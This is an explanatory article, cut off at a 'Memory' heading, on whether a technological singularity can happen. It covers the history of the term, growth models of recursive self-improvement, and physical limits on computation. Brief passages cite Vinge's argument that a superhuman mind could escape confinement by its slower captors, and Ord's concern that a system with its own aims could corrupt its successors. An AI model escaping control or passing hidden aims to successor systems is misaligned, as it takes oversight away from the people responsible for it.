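# Whether a technological singularity is physically possible, and whether anyone outside could see it

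## What "singularity" means and which claims are in dispute

A technological singularity is a hypothetical stage of history at which machines that improve machines make technical progress faster and faster, until it grows without limit or humans can no longer understand it. Most versions rely on artificial intelligence (AI). Once AI systems can do the research needed to build better ones, each generation speeds up the development of the next, a process called recursive self-improvement. The expected result is superintelligence, a system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. But the word has so many senses that two people can agree on everything that will happen and still disagree about whether to call it a singularity.

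### History of the term

The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam introduced the word to the discussion in 1958, in a memorial article about his colleague John von Neumann. Ulam recalled a conversation about the accelerating pace of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. He did not mention thinking machines, and the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, thought von Neumann meant ordinary progress.

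The British statistician I. J. Good brought machines into the idea in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine would design better machines than people can. Those machines would design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Later quotations often drop that condition. He thought it more likely than not that somebody would build such a machine before the century ended.

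Most of Good's argument holds up. A machine that beats people at designing machines can presumably design a better one. But Good didn't say how large the later gains would be or how long each would take. Suppose the first redesign adds 10 points on some scale of ability, and each later redesign adds half as much as the one before. The total gain then approaches 20 points but never passes it, so the machines could keep improving forever without an intelligence explosion.

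In a 1993 paper for a NASA symposium, Vinge combined Good's loop with von Neumann's word, "singularity". He listed several routes to a superhuman mind besides AI: computer networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. He wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, and he described science-fiction writers running into an "opaque wall" when they tried to imagine what came after it.

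The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularised the idea in 2005 with *The Singularity Is Near*, which predicted a singularity in 2045. Kurzweil bases his case on long-run trends. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2010) summarises his argument that each stage of technology supplies the tools for the next, so progress grows exponentially. On this account, when one method runs out, such as shrinking transistors, another replaces it. Success also attracts more resources, which raises the rate of exponential growth.

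Sandberg counted nine meanings of "technological singularity" in the literature. One is infinite progress, which he found few people, if any, thought plausible. Yet critics have taken the word for a claim about mathematical infinity and dismissed the subject as unphysical. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson gathered comments from thirteen people in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. One of them, the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford, objected that some resistance always keeps a singularity from being truly singular. Vinge agreed that nothing in his version had to become infinite, and told another commentator that the hint of infinity was probably the greatest weakness of the name. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) explained that he chose the name because a singularity in mathematics is a place where some regular behaviour breaks down, and no quantity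 need become infinite there.

### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

Whether a quantity can reach infinity depends on how it grows. Linear growth adds the same amount every year. Exponential growth adds the same percentage every year, so the quantity doubles at regular intervals. In the simplest hyperbolic growth, the percentage rises in proportion to the quantity, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before and the quantity passes every finite number before a definite date. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity.

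The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff published an argument in 1985 that shows how self-improvement might produce a singularity. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter, in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), considers it the most compelling reason to expect one. Suppose that engineers double the speed of computers every two years, and that AI systems of human ability then take over the engineering. After two years computer speed has doubled, so the AI systems do the next two years' work in one. The next doubling takes six months, and the one after that takes three. The waiting times, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, add up to four years.

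Here are the three kinds of growth side by side, all starting at 1 and all reaching 2 after two years:

| Years elapsed | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 2.9 | 3.7 | 16 |
| 3.99 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 400 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | no finite value |
| 20 | 11 | 1,024 | no finite value |

The curves stay close together for the first two years. After one year the hyperbolic curve is the lowest, at 1.33, so it is hard to tell from early measurements which curve a technology is on. Solomonoff's conclusion also depends on two assumptions. The first is that each doubling takes the same amount of work, although engineers tend to make the easy improvements first. The second is that every step in the loop, including factories and experiments, speeds up along with the computers.

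Growth can also be faster than any exponential without ever reaching infinity. Kurzweil's curve, for example, is an exponential whose rate rises exponentially, but its value is finite on every date. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that growth reaches infinity in finite time only if the times needed for all the successive gains add up to a finite total.

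Real growth often levels off. In logistic, or S-shaped, growth, the pace depends on both the present level and the room left below a ceiling, and the early part looks exponential. Sandberg suggests that knowledge might follow such a curve if the universe holds only a finite stock of useful facts, and notes that some writers use "singularity" for the point in the middle where growth stops accelerating and starts to slow. Ord similarly allows that a hyperbola might fit the early course of an intelligence explosion very closely and then fail near some upper limit. He is not sure that anyone working in the field expects growth to actually become infinite.

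### Verticality, superintelligence and unpredictability

In *Singularity and Predictability*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, another of the 1998 commentators, separated three claims that Vinge seemed to combine. The first, verticality, is that technology will at some point develop extremely fast. The second, superintelligence, is that people will create superhuman AI. The third, unpredictability, is that nobody can foresee anything beyond a certain date, except perhaps what follows directly from physics.

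Each claim could be true without the others. Bostrom imagined a world without superintelligence that had molecular manufacturing, a technology for building almost anything from its molecules up. Progress would be very fast by present standards, but human designers would still need several years to work out how to make most things that way, and other humans could follow their plans. Verticality, or something near it, would be true of this world, but the other claims would not.

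In Sandberg's simplest model, superintelligence arrives without vertical growth. Human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises by the same amount each year, so machines eventually surpass people without any acceleration. The crossing might still look sudden, because people notice differences near their own level more readily than differences far below it.

Unpredictability is harder to isolate because Bostrom's version is so strong. Weather forecasts fail after a couple of weeks, even though weather involves neither intelligence nor acceleration. A human society with steady technology might become unpredictable in much the same way, because so many of its parts affect one another. Even then, forecasters could probably predict some things, as climatologists do.

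Bostrom doubted that unpredictability would follow even if the other two claims were both true. He expected a superintelligence to spread through space in a sphere at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and he expected competing agents to behave in ways partly predictable from economics. He also pointed out that if the future were completely unpredictable, nobody would have a reason to steer towards a good outcome, because nobody could foresee the effects of present choices. In his reply, Vinge treated verticality as a plausible side effect of superintelligence, so speed is not part of his definition.

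The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) later sorted believers in a singularity into three schools along similar lines and observed that their strong claims tend to contradict one another. For example, someone who extends a smooth trend past the arrival of superhuman machines predicts what believers in unpredictability call unforeseeable. That person also assumes, contrary to Good's argument, that superhuman researchers would not change the trend.

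The term is still used loosely. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that the singularity was under way and described it as part of one continuous exponential with no decisive tipping point. His claim is about speed, and exponential growth never becomes infinite.

### Speed explosions and intelligence explosions

Hutter distinguishes growth in compute from growth in intelligence. A speed explosion is a rapid increase in compute, meaning the operations per second and the memory available to a system. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise of intelligence far beyond the human level, and an intelligence singularity is infinite intelligence in finite time. He uses "singularity" on its own only for an infinite change in some observable quantity in finite time, so someone can consistently reject a singularity in his sense and expect one in Vinge's.

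Computing speed can grow explosively without any increase in intelligence. Hutter imagines a computer that simulates a whole society. If its owners add hardware and run the inhabitants and their surroundings faster by the same factor, the inhabitants think the same thoughts in the same order and notice no change. Vinge had earlier doubted that running a dog's mind very fast for a thousand years of its own time would yield any human insight. He called a speeded-up human mind "weak superhumanity" and reserved "strong superhumanity" for a mind that differs in more than speed.

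Speed and intelligence are not entirely separate. Many programs give better answers when they have more time to compute, as Hutter concedes, so extra speed does add some intelligence. Solomonoff's four-year calculation covers only the speed of computers, not how much intelligence that speed adds. Concluding from it that intelligence would become unlimited requires a further argument.

### Infinity, ceilings and visibility

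With these distinctions in place, three questions come apart:

- Can the growth of machine capability become infinite in finite time?
- If it cannot, how high is the ceiling that physics or the nature of intelligence imposes?
- Would the process vanish from the view of an outsider, Hutter's name for an unaccelerated human who watches it, as opposed to an insider, a software mind that takes part?

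Whether anyone outside could see a singularity is a separate question from whether it is unpredictable in Bostrom's sense. Astronomers observe many supernovae that nobody forecast, and similarly, someone who could not have predicted an intelligence explosion might still be able to watch one.

A finite ceiling rules out only infinite growth. Hutter thinks physical law will probably rule out a singularity in the strict mathematical sense. He adds that present computers are so far below the physical limits that turning the planet into computronium, matter arranged as the best computer that physics allows, would be a reasonable approximation to a true one. The hyperbolic column of the table illustrates this. A ceiling at twice the starting level stops the growth after two years. A ceiling at a million times the starting level would stop it about two minutes before the end of the four years, if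 growth followed the curve all the way up. A real process would presumably fall below the curve earlier. Even so, the infinity is a small part of what such a model predicts. In Yudkowsky's strong version of the intelligence explosion, the chain reaction does meet physical limits, but only after creating minds orders of magnitude beyond the human level.

A ceiling also doesn't determine whether outsiders would see anything. A finite process can still run too fast for human instruments to follow, but outsiders might detect a very large computer by its heat.

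The height of the ceiling matters for catastrophic risk because progress can be dangerous without being infinite. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, concerns AI that drives a century of technological progress in a few years. A century of progress in four years would be a 25-fold speed-up, far smaller than the figures above. The paper lists consequences including new weapons of mass destruction, AI-enabled autocracies, and hard-to-reverse decisions arriving in rapid succession.

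Ord describes how self-improvement could add to the danger. It would probably speed up AI capabilities more than safety research or society's ability to respond. With larger jumps between models, people would lose the chance to learn from the faults of moderately powerful systems. A single system with aims of its own could corrupt all its successors, and a developer a few months ahead of its rivals could gain a lead they couldn't close. Each of these effects is larger the more AI can improve before it levels off.

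A low ceiling on intelligence would offer only limited protection from advanced machines, because they could still think much faster than people. Hutter doubts that humans are already near the top of the scale, but he cannot rule it out. If they are, machines would be cleverer than people, but people could still understand them. Vinge, arguing that nobody could keep a superhuman mind confined, asked his readers to imagine being locked up by captors who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner could spend a year planning an escape in about half a minute of the captors' time.

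## Mathematical models: when self-improvement would reach infinity

In 1996 Yudkowsky summarized the argument behind Solomonoff's four-year series in a few lines, which Hutter quotes in full. Yudkowsky wrote that once AI systems do the research, "Computing speed doubles every two subjective years of work", and a subjective year takes less calendar time as the computers speed up.

The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4 because halving every term gives the same series without its first term, so half the total equals the total minus 2. The total waiting time is still finite if each doubling takes 90% as long as the one before, which gives 20 years, or 99% as long, which gives 200 years. If every doubling takes the same time, the total is infinite and growth is exponential.

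The original argument, in Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), is more gradual, with artificial researchers joining the human ones bit by bit. Solomonoff took the human computer scientists of the day as one unit of research capacity. Spending on AI adds to that capacity at a rate that depends on how much computing a dollar buys. That amount grows at a percentage rate proportional to research capacity, and with humans alone it doubles every four years. Together, these relationships make capacity grow at a rate roughly proportional to its own square, so it reaches infinity in a finite time on any budget above zero. With a budget that could match the whole human community in one year at starting prices, this takes about 4½ years. With a tenth of that budget it takes 11 years, and with a hundredth, 21½.

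Solomonoff warned that when infinities like this occur in science, they usually mean that the equations break down nearby. He instead forecast at least hundredfold growth within the 11 years. But even that forecast relies on the end of the curve, because research capacity in his equation is still only about 12 times the human level one year before the infinity, and passes 100 times about six weeks before it.

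### The returns parameter

Solomonoff's series belongs to a family of models in which the speed of improvement is proportional to some power of present capability:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is a measure of capability, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, k is a constant, and the exponent r is the returns parameter. When A doubles, the speed of improvement rises by a factor of 2^r, so the percentage growth rate rises by a factor of 2^(r − 1). If r is 1, the percentage growth rate stays constant and growth is exponential. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. If r is above 1, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took, so the times add up to a finite total. Yudkowsky's exact halving corresponds to r = 2.

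To find the date of the infinity, collect the A terms on one side and integrate. For r above 1 and a starting value A₀, the result is

A(t) = A₀ / (1 − t/T)^(1/(r − 1)), with T = 1 / ((r − 1)g)

where g is the growth rate at the start, equal to kA₀^(r − 1). As t approaches T the denominator goes to zero and A goes to infinity. The date depends only on how fast A is growing at the start and how far r is above 1.

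If A starts at 1 with an initial growth rate of 50% a year, and r is 1.2, then T is 1/(0.2 × 0.5), or 10 years. The table compares this case with two others that start at the same rate.

| Years elapsed | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 7.6 | 12 | 32 |
| 9 | 25 | 90 | 100,000 |
| 9.9 | 31 | 141 | 10 billion |
| 10 | 32 | 148 | no finite value |
| 20 | 243 | 22,026 | no finite value |

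With r = 1.1, self-improvement would reach infinity after 20 years, and with r = 1.01, after 200. The roboticist Hans Moravec was surprised that a power of 2 was enough to produce a singularity. *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003) then solves the equation for powers closer and closer to 1. As the power approaches 1, the singularity moves further into the future, but it disappears only when the power is exactly 1.

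### Duplicated effort and harder ideas

Recent estimates of r start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 to describe how researchers produce ideas:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1 − β)

In this equation A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers duplicating work or getting in each other's way. If λ is 0.7, twice as many researchers make progress only 1.6 times as fast. The exponent β, which is above 0, allows for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers is fixed, the percentage growth rate of technology falls by a factor of 1.4 every time technology doubles. A fixed number of researchers therefore can't sustain even exponential growth, and Jones explained the exponential growth of technology by growth in the number of researchers.

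AI ties the number of researchers to the technology itself. Let A now stand for the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research it gets out of each unit of compute. If AI does all the research, the labour available is total compute, C, multiplied by efficiency, so L = CA. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1 + λ − β)

With compute held constant, this is the earlier power law with r = 1 + λ − β, so growth reaches infinity in finite time if λ is larger than β. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the AI workforce, which speeds up research by a factor of 2^λ, while the remaining ideas become harder to find by a factor of 2^β. With λ at 0.7 and β at 0.5, r is 1.2, as in the last column of the table. Swapping the two values gives an r of 0.8. In one estimate, from Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, λ is larger than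 β for AI software.

In this derivation, A measures how much research AI systems can do, and the equation doesn't model any single system becoming more intelligent. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* therefore calls the model an efficiency explosion or a labour explosion. Ord regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on raising intelligence. But it is a lower bound only if the power law holds, and economists chose the power law largely for convenience.

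### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

Suppose instead that the speed of improvement is any function of capability, f(A), as long as it stays above zero. Climbing a small distance dA then takes a time of dA/f(A), just as a journey takes its distance divided by its speed. The time to climb from A₀ all the way to infinity is the sum of these small times:

T = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

If the total is finite, there is a finite-time singularity; otherwise, A never becomes infinite. For a power law, the total is finite exactly when r is above 1.

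Ord uses this test to show that growth can outrun every exponential without reaching infinity in finite time. His main example is dA/dt = A log A, where log A is the natural logarithm, which rises by the same amount each time A doubles. The time needed to reach a given level is log(log A) plus a constant. This time grows extremely slowly as A rises, but it has no upper limit, so A would take forever to reach infinity. If A starts at 10, it reaches 100, then 10,000, then 100 million at equal intervals, with the number of zeros doubling each time. A hundred AI researchers might produce growth like this if each one's productivity rose in proportion to log A as their numbers grew.

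Kurzweil, the best-known advocate of the singularity, preferred this equation to a power law for the same reason, so he did not expect a mathematical singularity. In a 2003 exchange with Vinge and Moravec that Ord cites, he found it hard to explain how anyone could get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world".

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) first assumed that every addition to the world's knowledge multiplies computing power, and that computers produce knowledge at a rate proportional to their power. Under these assumptions, growth reaches infinity, which is a singularity. He decided that the first assumption was too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete, and he tried weaker versions. Growth still reached infinity when computing power grew only as the square of knowledge, but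 it was exponential when computing power grew in direct proportion to knowledge.

Four years later, Moravec found the border between growth that reaches infinity in finite time and growth that doesn't. The function A log A gives no singularity, but A(log A)² does. Multiplying A log A by log(log A) gives faster growth that still never becomes infinite, but raising log(log A) to any power above 1 produces a singularity. The same pattern holds for each further logarithm. In a continuous model, then, growth that is faster than exponential but never infinite occupies a very narrow band, and a slight increase in duplicated effort could push growth below it.

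### Generation time

All these equations assume that each improvement immediately speeds up the next, but real feedback takes time. Ord points out that even the howl of a microphone near its loudspeaker rises in steps, because the sound has to cross the gap before the microphone can pick it up again. For AI, the time taken by one trip around the self-improvement loop, called the generation time, can be months or years.

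Fixed generation times make a singularity impossible. In the growth law behind the four-year series, A starts at 1 and rises at a rate of A²/4 per year, so with continuous growth it becomes infinite after four years. If the improvements instead arrive once a year, each adding A²/4, A is only 3.7 after four years. It reaches 3,200 after eight years and 1.6 trillion after ten, but it is finite on every date. The same holds for any growth law, because only finitely many rounds occur before a given date and each adds a finite amount.

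A short doubling time therefore does not show that a singularity is coming. In the tenth year of this example, A grows by a factor of about 640,000, equivalent to doubling every 19 days, although the loop still takes a full year.

Generation times can shrink as AI speeds up research, however. Ord proves that capability then reaches infinity in finite time if and only if two conditions hold:

- The generation times of all the successive rounds add up to a finite total.
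- The gains from all the rounds add up to infinity.

He calls the first the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher who puzzled over how infinitely many steps could fit into a finite time. The proof has three cases. If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many rounds finish before any given date, so their total gain is finite. If the gains add up to a finite total, capability never exceeds the starting level plus that total. If both conditions hold, infinitely many rounds finish by a definite date, and their gains carry capability past every finite level before then.

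Large gains can't produce a singularity if the rounds shorten too slowly. Suppose the first round takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on. These times add up to infinity, so there is no singularity, even if every round multiplies A by 2^A. Suppose instead that round n takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. The times add up to about a hundred years and the gains add up to infinity, so there is a singularity.

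Solomonoff's series meets both conditions because its generation times halve, but much slower acceleration would also be enough. If the time each generation takes is inversely proportional to its speed, it is enough for speed to rise as the square of the generation number, while a rise in direct proportion to that number is too slow. The exact border between fast enough and too slow is the same ladder of logarithms that Moravec found.

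To an observer, the border between sequences that reach a singularity and those that don't may matter less than it seems. Generation times of 1 year, ½ year, ⅓ year and so on never produce a singularity, but the first million generations would take only about 14 years.

Research may not proceed in distinct generations, because many projects overlap and start at different times. Ord also considers a continuous version in which the speed of improvement depends on capability at some earlier time, say a year ago. A fixed delay rules out a singularity even without distinct generations. During any one year, the speed depends only on finite levels of capability that the system has already reached, so capability at the end of that year is finite too.

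A singularity needs a loop that takes less than a second, then less than a microsecond, and so on without end. Ord thinks this is highly unlikely. Some loops are already short. An AI system can redesign the software around it in seconds, but such changes touch only a small part of what makes AI better at research, and he expects the improvements to run out quickly if the model inside stays the same. Better training methods take months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology could take decades. AI might shorten all of these loops greatly and still leave some minimum time for each. This is a judgement about engineering and doesn't follow from the theorem, but anyone who expects a true singularity has to believe that no such minimum exists.

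### From acceleration to a plateau

If generation time does have a floor, an intelligence explosion could go through several phases. Ord finds the following course plausible, assuming that every round raises capability by the same percentage:

1. Human researchers do the work, and capability grows exponentially at human speed.
2. AI takes over more of the research and generation time falls. The growth rate climbs, so growth is faster than exponential.
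3. Generation time reaches its floor, and growth becomes exponential again at a much higher, machine-speed rate.
4. Capability nears its ceiling and levels off.

For example, suppose that each round doubles capability, that the first takes 12 months, and that each later round is 10% shorter. If rounds can keep getting shorter indefinitely, they add up to 120 months, and capability becomes infinite after ten years. If no round can take less than a month, the rounds stop getting shorter after the 24th, a little over nine years in, when capability is about 17 million times its starting level. Capability then doubles every month, growing by a factor of about 4,000 a year, until some other limit stops it.

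The floor prevents capability from reaching infinity, but most of the explosive growth remains. Because of the floor, a hyperbola fitted to the first nine years would match them very well but fail soon afterward, well before capability came near a ceiling. If each round added a fixed amount instead of a fixed percentage, growth in the third phase would be only linear.

### A singularity that failed to arrive

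Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot calculated in *Doomsday* (1960) that the human population would approach infinity, a mathematical singularity, on Friday 13 November 2026 if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. On their curve, population is close to inversely proportional to the time left before that date, so each doubling takes about half of the time left. According to *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026), population was doubling about every 30 years in 1960, and if it had followed the curve, it would have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025.

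The exact day was a joke. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and that von Foerster's paper gave the date an error of plus or minus five and a half years. Time reported that von Foerster did not expect a literal infinity either.

The curve itself was a serious forecast, and by Shendruk's comparison it matched the real population for about three decades, until the 1990s. The percentage growth rate had already peaked in the 1960s, so the feedback was weakening long before the population diverged from the curve. People were having fewer children, which the equation did not account for.

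Population is a useful comparison for AI because economists have proposed that it grows through a similar feedback loop, in which more people produce more ideas and better technology supports more people. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer found that over the very long run, population had grown at a percentage rate roughly proportional to its size, which corresponds to r = 2. *Imminent Peak of World Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) fitted data from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found that hyperbolic growth began only around 1700, with the fitted curve reaching a singularity in 2030. The hyperbola described about three centuries of growth, during which population rose roughly tenfold.

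This supports the modest reading of singular models, that they describe an acceleration for a while and then fail. A hyperbola can explain why the growth rate keeps rising, which an exponential can't. The date at which it reaches infinity is best read as the time before which some force left out of the equation must take over. But we can't tell from the date what that force will be or how high the curve will have climbed. Those who apply hyperbolas to AI hope the fit will hold over many orders of magnitude, whereas the population curve held over about one.

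### Why data cannot settle the question

Even a perfect fit would not prove that growth is heading for infinity. Whether the blow-up integral is finite depends on how f(A) behaves at all levels up to infinity, and data cover only the levels a process has already reached. For example, two AI systems could both have r = 1.2 until their capability has risen a millionfold, after which one continues as before and the other drops to r = 1. Only the first has a singularity, but their records up to that point are identical. A process that has always looked exponential may also speed up later and become infinite.

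Growth rates can also rise steadily without growth being hyperbolic, though someone used to the power law might confuse the two. In Ord's example, capability grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the pattern continues, capability follows e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which grows faster than any exponential but is finite on every date.

Noisy measurements make it even harder to tell whether a process will reach infinity when r is close to 1. If a process starts out growing at 50% a year, a thousandfold rise in capability lifts its growth rate to about 54% when r is 1.01 and lowers it to about 47% when r is 0.99. Measurements of AI capability are probably too rough to distinguish these two cases, though only the first ever reaches infinity, after 200 years. The result also depends on the choice of scale, since some ways of measuring capability can create or remove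 a singularity.

A measured r above 1 is still evidence for an explosion, and a value below 1 is evidence against one. Ord suggests also watching how r is changing and how far generation times can fall. He proposes that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times, which, unlike r, a company can work out from its own calendar.

### Adding power, data and money

*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, November 2025) is a more ambitious attempt to connect the equations with measurements. It replaces exact growth laws with upper and lower bounds. If capability, once past some level, always improves at least as fast as a power law with an exponent above 1, it reaches infinity by a calculable date. If it never improves faster than some function whose blow-up integral is infinite, it can't reach infinity in finite time.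 This is the same integral test as Ord's, but it doesn't require knowing the exact growth law.

The derivation of r above held compute constant, but the framework also lets resources respond to capability. It adds up every route by which a 1% rise in capability speeds up further improvement. Suppose that a 1% rise speeds up improvement by 0.8% directly, through better software, and also brings in 0.6% more compute. If each extra 1% of compute speeds up improvement by 0.5%, the compute route adds 0.3%. The total is then 1.1% for each 1% rise in capability, which is above the threshold of 1, although the software effect alone would be below it.

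Money can limit the second route. Jafari and colleagues show that if lenders cap borrowing and chip prices rise with demand, capital grows at most exponentially in the long run, and compute grows at most in proportion to capital. But their sum uses the response of compute to capital where it should use the response of compute to capability. The two are equal only if capital grows in proportion to capability.

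The framework's continuous equations also come from letting the interval between updates shrink to zero. Under Ord's theorem, a singularity requires generation times to shrink towards zero fast enough, which the framework in effect assumes. An infinity can therefore be possible in the framework even where a minimum generation time would prevent it.

The statistical test is weaker than the theorems. The paper treats the absence of a singularity as certified if data on power, bandwidth and benchmark scores fail to show a total above 1 and improvement stays within hardware limits. But poor data will often fail to show anything, and even perfect data don't cover levels of capability that no system has reached. The paper's standard scale of capability is also a problem because it has a finite maximum, which a system reaches when it makes no avoidable errors on the chosen benchmarks. Capability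 on that scale therefore can't become infinite, whatever the data show, although the speed of improvement could.

In the model of Jafari and colleagues, a limited power supply doesn't always prevent a singularity, in which capability reaches infinity in finite time. A data centre's maximum power supply limits how fast it can process information. The speed of improvement is this processing rate multiplied by the capability the system gains from each bit it processes, and that gain can rise with capability. If the gain per bit rises no faster than in direct proportion to capability, a power limit rules out a singularity. If it rises as the square of capability, a singularity occurs even on a fixed supply of electricity.

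## Physical theory: the most that matter and energy can compute

The growth equations contain no constants of nature, so they can't be used to work out how far growth would go before matter or energy ran out. Physicists have derived four bounds on computation that help show where that limit lies. In the table, k is Boltzmann's constant, T is absolute temperature, h is Planck's constant, ħ is h divided by 2π, c is the speed of light, m is mass, E is energy and R is the radius of the computer.

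| Bound | What it limits | Formula | Value for one kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landauer | Heat released per erased bit | at least kT ln 2 | 3 × 10^37 erasures at room temperature, if all the mass becomes energy |
| Bremermann | Bits processed per second | mc²/h | 1.4 × 10^50 |
| Margolus–Levitin | Operations per second | 4E/h | 5.4 × 10^50 |
| Bekenstein | Bits stored | 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) | 1.6 × 10^42 in a one-litre sphere |

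### Heat from erasing bits

The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing a bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, now called the Landauer limit. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues, 2025) gives this as 2.9 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature. The microscopic laws of physics are reversible, so two different starting states always lead to two different end states. But an erased bit ends up as 0 whether it began as 0 or 1. If the computer's memory no longer holds the information about how the bit began, that information must have passed into the random motion of nearby molecules, which is heat.

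The Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, falls with temperature. One watt allows at most 3.5 × 10^20 erasures a second at room temperature and about a hundred times as many at 3 degrees above absolute zero, roughly the temperature of empty space. The limit therefore caps computing only if the power supply is fixed and the computer can't be cooled below a certain temperature.

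Experimenters have come close to the Landauer limit. *Approaching Landauer's limit in a single superconducting vortex memory bit* (2026) describes a bit stored using a vortex, a tiny whirlpool of current in a superconductor. As a functioning memory bit, it used about five times the Landauer limit in energy at 150,000 cycles a second. Under continuous driving, its energy use fell below the limit, but the vortex could not hold information long enough to serve as a memory.

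Since only erasure requires this minimum energy, a computer that never erases anything could in principle avoid it. In 1973, Charles Bennett worked out how such a computer, called a reversible computer, could work. It keeps a record of every step, copies out the answer, and then runs all the steps backwards, which clears the record without erasing it.

Correcting errors produces some heat even in a reversible machine, because the machine has to discard the information about which error occurred. Reilly and Lloyd (2025), in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, calculate that an error rate of ε per step requires discarding about ε log(1/ε) bits per step. For one error in 10^15 steps, this is about 5 × 10^-14 bits. The heat per step is then 20 trillion times below the Landauer limit, but the total still grows in proportion to the length of the calculation. A reversible machine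 must also run slowly to waste little heat. It can do much more computing with a given store of energy, but this doesn't make infinite speed more achievable.

### Energy and speed

In 1962, Hans Bremermann proposed that a computer of mass m can process at most about mc²/h bits a second. He reasoned from the uncertainty principle that a measurement lasting a time t can distinguish energy levels only if they are at least about h/t apart. Later physicists rejected this reasoning because the uncertainty principle does not set a minimum time for measuring energy. Even so, his figure is exactly a quarter of the modern limit.

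The modern limit comes from Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* (1998). They asked how soon a quantum system can reach a state that a measurement could distinguish from its starting state with certainty. A flipped bit is the simplest example. *Spacetime foam* (2008) contains a short version of the proof:

1. A quantum state is a combination of parts with definite energies E₁, E₂ and so on, in proportions p₁, p₂ and so on. Each part oscillates at a frequency proportional to its energy.
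2. After a time t, the overlap between the new state and the old one has a real part equal to the sum of pₙ cos(2πEₙt/h). The sum of pₙ sin(2πEₙt/h) gives the size of its imaginary part. For a fully distinguishable state, both sums must be zero.
3. For any x that is not negative, cos x is at least 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). Applying this to every part and adding up gives 0 ≥ 1 − 4Et/h, where E is the average energy above the lowest possible level.
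4. So t is at least h/4E.

The less energy a system has, the more slowly it oscillates and the longer it takes to change into a different state. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) gives the maximum rate as 6 × 10^33 changes per second for each joule of energy. Some systems reach this limit exactly, but *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) proves that a system can't if its state contains some share of every possible state. Anything in thermal equilibrium above absolute zero is in such a state.

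Turning this into a limit on computing assumes that each operation takes the computer to a state fully distinguishable from the one before. Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, shows that operations need not do this. In his design, a quantum clock tracks how many logic gates have acted. The clock starts as a wave spread over many neighbouring readings, and this wave travels along the line of gates like a free particle.

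Suppose that G gates do the useful work and the wave is about G readings wide, with idle gates at both ends to give it room. After one gate, the wave has barely moved, so the new state overlaps almost completely with the old one. About G gates must act before the wave has moved its full width and become fully distinguishable from its starting state. The whole calculation passes through only about three distinguishable states, however long it is. The speed per unit of energy therefore grows in proportion to G, without limit.

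This doesn't make a computer infinitely fast. If the forces between its parts keep a fixed strength, Jordan's machine needs less energy as G grows but gets no faster. Making it faster requires stronger forces. Nobody knows whether a better design could avoid that, or whether such a delicate low-energy state could survive noise.

Jordan himself thinks unlimited speed is unlikely, and suggests a different limit, set by the time a signal needs to travel between neighbouring quantum bits, or qubits. If they are 10^-10 metres apart, about the size of an atom, light takes 3 × 10^-19 seconds. A kilogram of matter with 10^25 qubits could then perform roughly 10^43 two-qubit operations a second, whatever its energy. That is tens of millions of times below the Margolus–Levitin figure. Denser matter would raise this limit, but only until it could get no denser. Jordan's argument seriously weakens the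 usual proof of a speed limit, but gives much less reason to doubt that a limit exists.

### Memory

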